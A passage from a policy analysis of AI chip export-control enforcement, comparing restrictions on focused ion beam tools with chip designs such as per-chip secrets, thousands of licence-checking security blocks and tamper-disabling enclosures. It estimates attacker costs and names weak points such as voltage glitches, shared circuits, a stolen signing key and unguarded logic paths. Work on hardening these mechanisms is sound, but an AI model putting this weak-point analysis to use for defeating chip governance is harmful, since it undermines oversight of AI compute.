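Domestic tools also make an attacker's work easier to keep secret. A Chinese laboratory that buys a FIB from a Chinese company files no application with a foreign government and gets no visits from a foreign supplier's service engineers. Chinese makers could also supply attackers in other countries, including those that already struggle to buy from the West.

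### Years of delay against the life of a chip

The transmission microscope programme gives some idea of how long replacement takes. According to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, research began in 2016, the Guangzhou laboratory assembled a full engineering team in 2020, and the first product came out in January 2024. 马 (2026), in *国产120kV冷冻透射电子显微镜发布*, reports that the frozen-sample version took five years of work. CIQTEK's 200 kV model came ten years after the research that began in 2016.

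An editing FIB could take less time, because CIQTEK already makes an ion column and sells a complete instrument. But editing advanced chips reliably takes practice as well as hardware, which could make it take longer. The delays below are judgements based on these two considerations, and they assume that allies join the control, that it covers components, and that nobody smuggles in a suitable tool.

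| What the attacker needs | Delay from a control | Share of a chip's three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| An SEM to map a chip | None to 1 year | Up to a third |
| A few FIBs, for a chip that FIBs already in China can edit | None | None |
| A few FIBs, for a chip that needs better ones | 2 to 5 years | Two-thirds or more |
| About 60 FIBs, for a chip that needs better ones | 4 to 8 years | All of it |

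In the last two rows, time is counted from when the chip goes on sale. The chip's designers need a FIB that can edit it by then, to correct their prototypes, so without export controls an attacker could buy the same model immediately. If export controls forced a two-year wait and the attacker then spent six months working on the method, only six months of the chip's useful life would remain.

The delay matters less if owners keep their chips for longer. The three-year figure fits companies that can buy each new generation, but an owner who depends on smuggled processors may run them for six years, and a two-year delay would cover only a third of that time. One good smuggled FIB could cut the wait for a class break from years to months, though an attacker who needs 60 would still have to find 59 more.

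## Chip designs that would make tool capacity the limit

An attacker who needs 60 good focused ion beam (FIB) tools is much easier to delay than one who needs only one. Chip designers can make attackers need many tools by ensuring that each chip takes slow, precise work to defeat.

Petrie and Aarne (2025) write in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a state's ability to scale up a hardware attack depends on the success rate, time and cost of each modification, and on the availability of equipment. Stealing data might take one compromised device, while escaping a licensing scheme could take thousands or millions. The paper doesn't propose a control on instruments.

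Three design choices make it more likely that an attacker will have to work on each chip individually: giving every chip its own secrets, building in many independent checks, and using enclosures that disable the chip when someone opens them.

### A separate secret for each chip

If all chips share a secret, extracting it once can defeat them all, a class break like the one with the pay-TV cards. If each chip has its own secret, the attacker must repeat the extraction for every chip, so it becomes a cost per chip instead of a fixed cost. At the earlier figure of $5,600 per working chip, defeating 10,000 chips would cost $56 million. The authority that checks the chips can also cancel one stolen key without affecting the others.

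*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), an earlier proposal by Petrie, rates a unique chip ID as highly important for licensing, unless the chip requests a new licence each time it starts.

Giving each chip its own secret helps little if the secret only protects something that is the same on every chip. Petrie and Aarne consider deriving a key from the electrical properties of a chip's enclosure and using it to decrypt the firmware. Opening the enclosure would destroy the key. But a sophisticated attacker would need to obtain the decrypted firmware only once to unlock every chip, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

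Separate secrets also do not fix any design flaws. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the design between chips, so that a successful attack works on only a fraction of them. Petrie would instead put several kinds of security circuit in each chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat every kind before even one chip worked.

### Thousands of checks on one chip

Petrie's 2024 proposal used security hardware that chips already had. He later wrote that such schemes could be vulnerable to physical attacks on single points of failure. His 2025 design spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each of which checks licences independently:

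1. The block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the authority that issues licences.
2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring, then adds to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work.

That share could be as simple as sending data left or right. If part of the chip sends data the wrong way, the whole computation goes wrong. The authority never has to send an "off" signal, which an owner could block by disconnecting the chip.

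Each block has 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures, and 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Petrie gives no price, but 0.5% of a $30,000 chip is $150, and the added silicon should cost less than that because silicon is only part of a chip's cost. The main expense would probably be engineering. Petrie warns that the blocks could complicate the chip's layout and that faulty ones could stop legitimate work.

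The design is meant to stop anyone from using more than about 10,000 chips without permission. The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret, non-state project with $1 billion to spend, and he treats a state as the harder case.

| Attack | Petrie's main countermeasures |
|---|---|
| Disturbing the chip with voltage or a laser | Blocks check licences at random times, and detectors reset the allowance |
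| Editing circuits with a FIB | Thousands of edits per chip, with security transistors placed next to ones the chip needs |
| Extracting secrets | The main design stores only public keys |
| Running work on unguarded parts of the chip | Several blocks guard every path |
| Adding a weakness at the factory | Auditors check the design and take apart a sample of chips |

Petrie's design study includes no prototype or test results. Petrie doesn't estimate how long a block would take to defeat, so any figure for the attacker's workload has to start from an assumption.

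### An example with 1,000 blocks

If an attacker had to alter 1,000 blocks on each chip and spent 10 minutes on each block, one chip would take 167 tool-hours. At 6,000 hours a year per instrument, 10,000 chips would take 278 tool-years.

The attacker would need 93 instruments to finish in three years. The earlier estimates put China's stock of suitable FIBs in 2023 at 20 to 190, so China may or may not have had enough. The work would also take operators about 830 person-years, unless software did most of it. At $200 an hour for instrument and operator, the work on each chip would cost $33,000, slightly more than the chip itself, but a state that can't buy the chips legally might still pay that.

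Ruined chips raise the cost further. The table assumes that one failed alteration ruins a chip and that the operator tests the chip only at the end.

| Success rate per block | Chips that survive | Cost per working chip | Tool-years for 10,000 working chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 90% | $40,000 | 307 |
| 99.9% | 37% | $142,000 | 755 |
| 99% | 0.004% | Over $1 billion | Over 6 million |

A control that left attackers with slightly worse instruments could therefore have a large effect. If it lowered the success rate from 99.99% to 99.9%, the attacker would need about two and a half times as many tool-years and pay three and a half times as much per chip.

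But the last row weakens the case for export controls. The earlier comparison of foreign and Chinese FIBs assumed that a good foreign instrument succeeds 99% of the time. If that is right, nobody could defeat 1,000 blocks this way with any FIB on sale, and restricting exports would add no protection.

Export controls matter most when only good instruments can defeat a chip's protections. With 100 blocks instead of 1,000, a 99% success rate per block would leave 37% of chips working, while a 95% rate would leave 0.6%. Export controls may therefore be more useful for a smaller version of Petrie's design than for the full one. The number of blocks at which they would be most useful depends on how reliably FIBs can edit advanced chips.

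### What would make the attack easier

The 278 tool-years depend on the attacker having to treat each block separately.

| Case | Tool-hours per chip | Tool-years for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 167 | 278 |
| Each block takes an hour | 1,000 | 1,667 |
| Automation cuts the work to one minute per block | 17 | 28 |
| Defeating half the blocks is enough | 83 | 139 |
| Ten shared parts control all the blocks | 1.7 | 2.8 |
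| Software can exploit a flaw in the logic | None | None after the research |

Petrie says in the introduction that an attacker has to defeat "every single" block, but later says "the majority". At a 99.9% success rate, having to defeat only half the blocks would cut the cost per working chip from $142,000 to $47,000. Makers already sell processors with a few faulty sections switched off, so an attacker might accept a chip that only partly works. To prevent this, designers would have to put the blocks on paths the whole chip depends on.

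Shared parts are a more serious risk. In one of Petrie's alternative designs, each block records used licences in permanent memory, which needs a high voltage to write. Several blocks would probably share the circuit that supplies this voltage. Petrie notes that an attacker might disable the supply, and the blocks could then accept old licences again. His main design avoids this by using random numbers. The blocks also share the circuits that carry licences around the chip, but their security doesn't depend on those circuits, so tampering with them wouldn't produce a valid licence.

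The authority's private key is a shared weak point outside the chip. Anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences without tampering with any chip. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day. That comes to about 23,000 signatures a second, so the key would be in constant use and couldn't be stored offline. He suggests requiring several parties to sign together and using different keys for different batches of chips.

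The figure would also be lower if an attacker could disrupt many blocks at once. A FIB can't do this because it works on one spot at a time, and using more FIBs shortens the project without changing the total tool-hours. But a voltage disturbance can reach every block simultaneously through the power supply, which is why Petrie wants the blocks to check licences at different times. If that precaution failed, an attacker with cheap equipment might achieve what would otherwise take hundreds of tool-years.

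More blocks don't always mean more work for an attacker. In another of Petrie's alternatives, the block uses no cryptography, only a long secret that it shares with the authority. He estimates that an attacker who had seen five years of licences would need about a year to guess a new one, because the block allows only one guess per second. But the attacker could work on every block at once, so 1,000 would take little longer than one.

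A flaw in the chip's logic would be the worst case, because if designers left one useful path unguarded, the attacker could rewrite its software to use that path on every chip. Independent review of the design before production would do more to prevent this than an export control.

### Enclosures that disable an opened chip

Sealing the chip in an enclosure with its own sensors adds another obstacle. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing each AI chip together with a small processor that checks how the owner uses the chip. An attempt to break in would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the AI chip.

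The sensors might measure the resistance of a fine wire mesh in the enclosure's walls, or how radio waves travel inside. A battery would keep them running if the owner cut the power. If they detected a break-in, a capacitor could send a damaging voltage through the chip, and designers could add this capacitor to existing chip models. The chip could instead contain thousands of tiny one-way switches that permanently disable it, but makers would have to build those in from the start.

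An enclosure raises the attacker's costs mainly because failed attempts to open it destroy chips. If 40% of attempts fail, the attacker loses an average of $12,000 per $30,000 chip before work on the silicon begins. Research also costs more, because the attacker ruins more chips while learning.

Designers also have to choose how many chips to put in one enclosure. Petrie and Aarne think larger enclosures would be quicker to develop, but an attacker would only have to open one to reach several chips. If opening an enclosure takes 100 hours at $200 an hour, the work costs $20,000 for a single chip but less than $300 per chip for a rack of 72, although a failed attempt could destroy the whole rack.

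The size of the enclosure also affects how much an export control would help. Petrie and Aarne expect that tampering with a chip inside a chip-sized enclosure would probably require advanced equipment such as a FIB. Getting into a sealed rack may depend more on practice and ordinary workshop tools. A larger enclosure could still keep a FIB away from the chip, so using both sizes would protect the chip better than either alone.

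Petrie and colleagues want these enclosures to withstand even highly motivated states, but Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best existing ones, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. When they wrote, only four devices on sale had the highest rating under the US standard for security processors, and nobody had publicly broken them. That is limited reassurance, because a state that broke one would have no reason to announce it.

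The rated devices are also very different from AI chips. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the enclosure has to let that heat out without giving an attacker a way in. O'Gara and colleagues say existing tamper protections have not been extensively tested on high-performance AI chips.

False alarms could be expensive too. If each enclosure wrongly disabled its chip once a century on average, an owner of 100,000 chips would lose 1,000 a year, worth $30 million. Enclosures would also make repairs difficult, since designers would prefer ones that nobody can reopen. Petrie and Aarne note that Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,000 H100s, had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and that hardware problems caused most of the unexpected ones.

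Petrie and colleagues think complete trust in such protections wouldn't be justified until they had been widely used, so early versions would probably need occasional physical inspections. Aarne and Petrie likewise recommend a register of chips and random checks for tampering. But a buyer of smuggled chips won't register them or admit inspectors, so the enclosure has to work without inspections, and a shortage of good instruments could make a real difference to whether it does.

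### Comparing better design with a control on instruments

Adding security blocks to each chip has much the same effect on the number of chips an attacker can defeat as reducing the number of instruments the attacker has. The table shows how many chips an attacker could treat in three years at 10 minutes per block, leaving out ruined chips. The instrument numbers are the low and high estimates of China's stock in 2023.

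| | 20 instruments | 190 instruments |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 blocks | 2,160 chips | 20,520 chips |
| 10,000 blocks | 216 chips | 2,052 chips |

Increasing the number of blocks from 1,000 to 10,000 helps about as much as limiting the attacker to 20 instruments instead of 190. The added blocks would take up less than 0.5% of the chip and would work against attackers in every country, including countries that make the instruments. Export controls would need allied support for years, and Chinese toolmakers could eventually undo their effect. Where independent checks take up so little space, designers should add them before governments restrict instruments.

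| | Control on instruments | Better chip design |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work alone? | No, because the chip must already block cheaper attacks | Yes, if the checks are truly independent and too hard for the best instruments |
| When does the other help most? | Always | When good instruments can defeat the chip but worse ones can't |
| How soon does it start to work? | Letters to makers could stop new sales quickly, but existing instruments remain | About 4 to 8 years for hardware built into the chip |
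| What weakens it over time? | Smuggling and Chinese substitutes | Newly discovered flaws, which makers can fix in the next generation |

The figure of 4 to 8 years comes from Petrie and Aarne, who allow one to four years to change all the leading chip designs, then add the 2.7 to 3.9 years that older chips stay useful at the frontier. If chipmakers began in January 2027, the process would finish between late 2030 and late 2034.

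Some protection could come sooner. Petrie and Aarne think a team could develop a tamper-evident enclosure for existing hardware within one to three years. They estimate that a wider research programme, including a processor to check how owners use their chips, would cost $10 million to $100 million. Governments could fund that research for roughly what a narrow control on FIBs might cost toolmakers in a year of lost sales, estimated earlier at $18 million to $210 million. The research and the control wouldn't provide the same protection, though, because the programme would not pay for redesigning Nvidia's processors.

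An export control has to start early to keep the attacker's stock of instruments small, but nobody will know how much the chip's security depends on that stock until engineers have designed and tested the chip. Governments that combined the two approaches would therefore have to restrict sales years before they knew whether the restriction was necessary. They could reduce that uncertainty by paying laboratories to attack prototype security blocks with several generations of FIB. The results would also help them set the threshold for a control.

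### Chips already sold

Security blocks can't be added to finished chips. Controlling instruments doesn't help with chips that have no governance mechanism, because an attacker has nothing to defeat. Makers could add some checks through a firmware update, but the owner would have to install it. Aarne and Petrie suggest using sales records to take a census of existing chips, then recalling some to fit new protections. That might work for large cloud companies but probably not for smugglers.

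The problem shrinks as companies install new chips. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips grows by a factor of 2.3 each year. If that continued, today's chips would supply about 8% of the total after three years. They would still provide a large amount of computing power, and their share would be larger if growth slowed.

The case for export controls on failure-analysis instruments is stronger for governed chips sold before designers have perfected the mechanism. Owners will keep these chips for years, and makers can't fix weak wiring after sale, though they can fix firmware flaws. Controlling instruments is one of the few ways to make chips already sold harder to defeat. It would help only if the attack needs better instruments than the owner already has.
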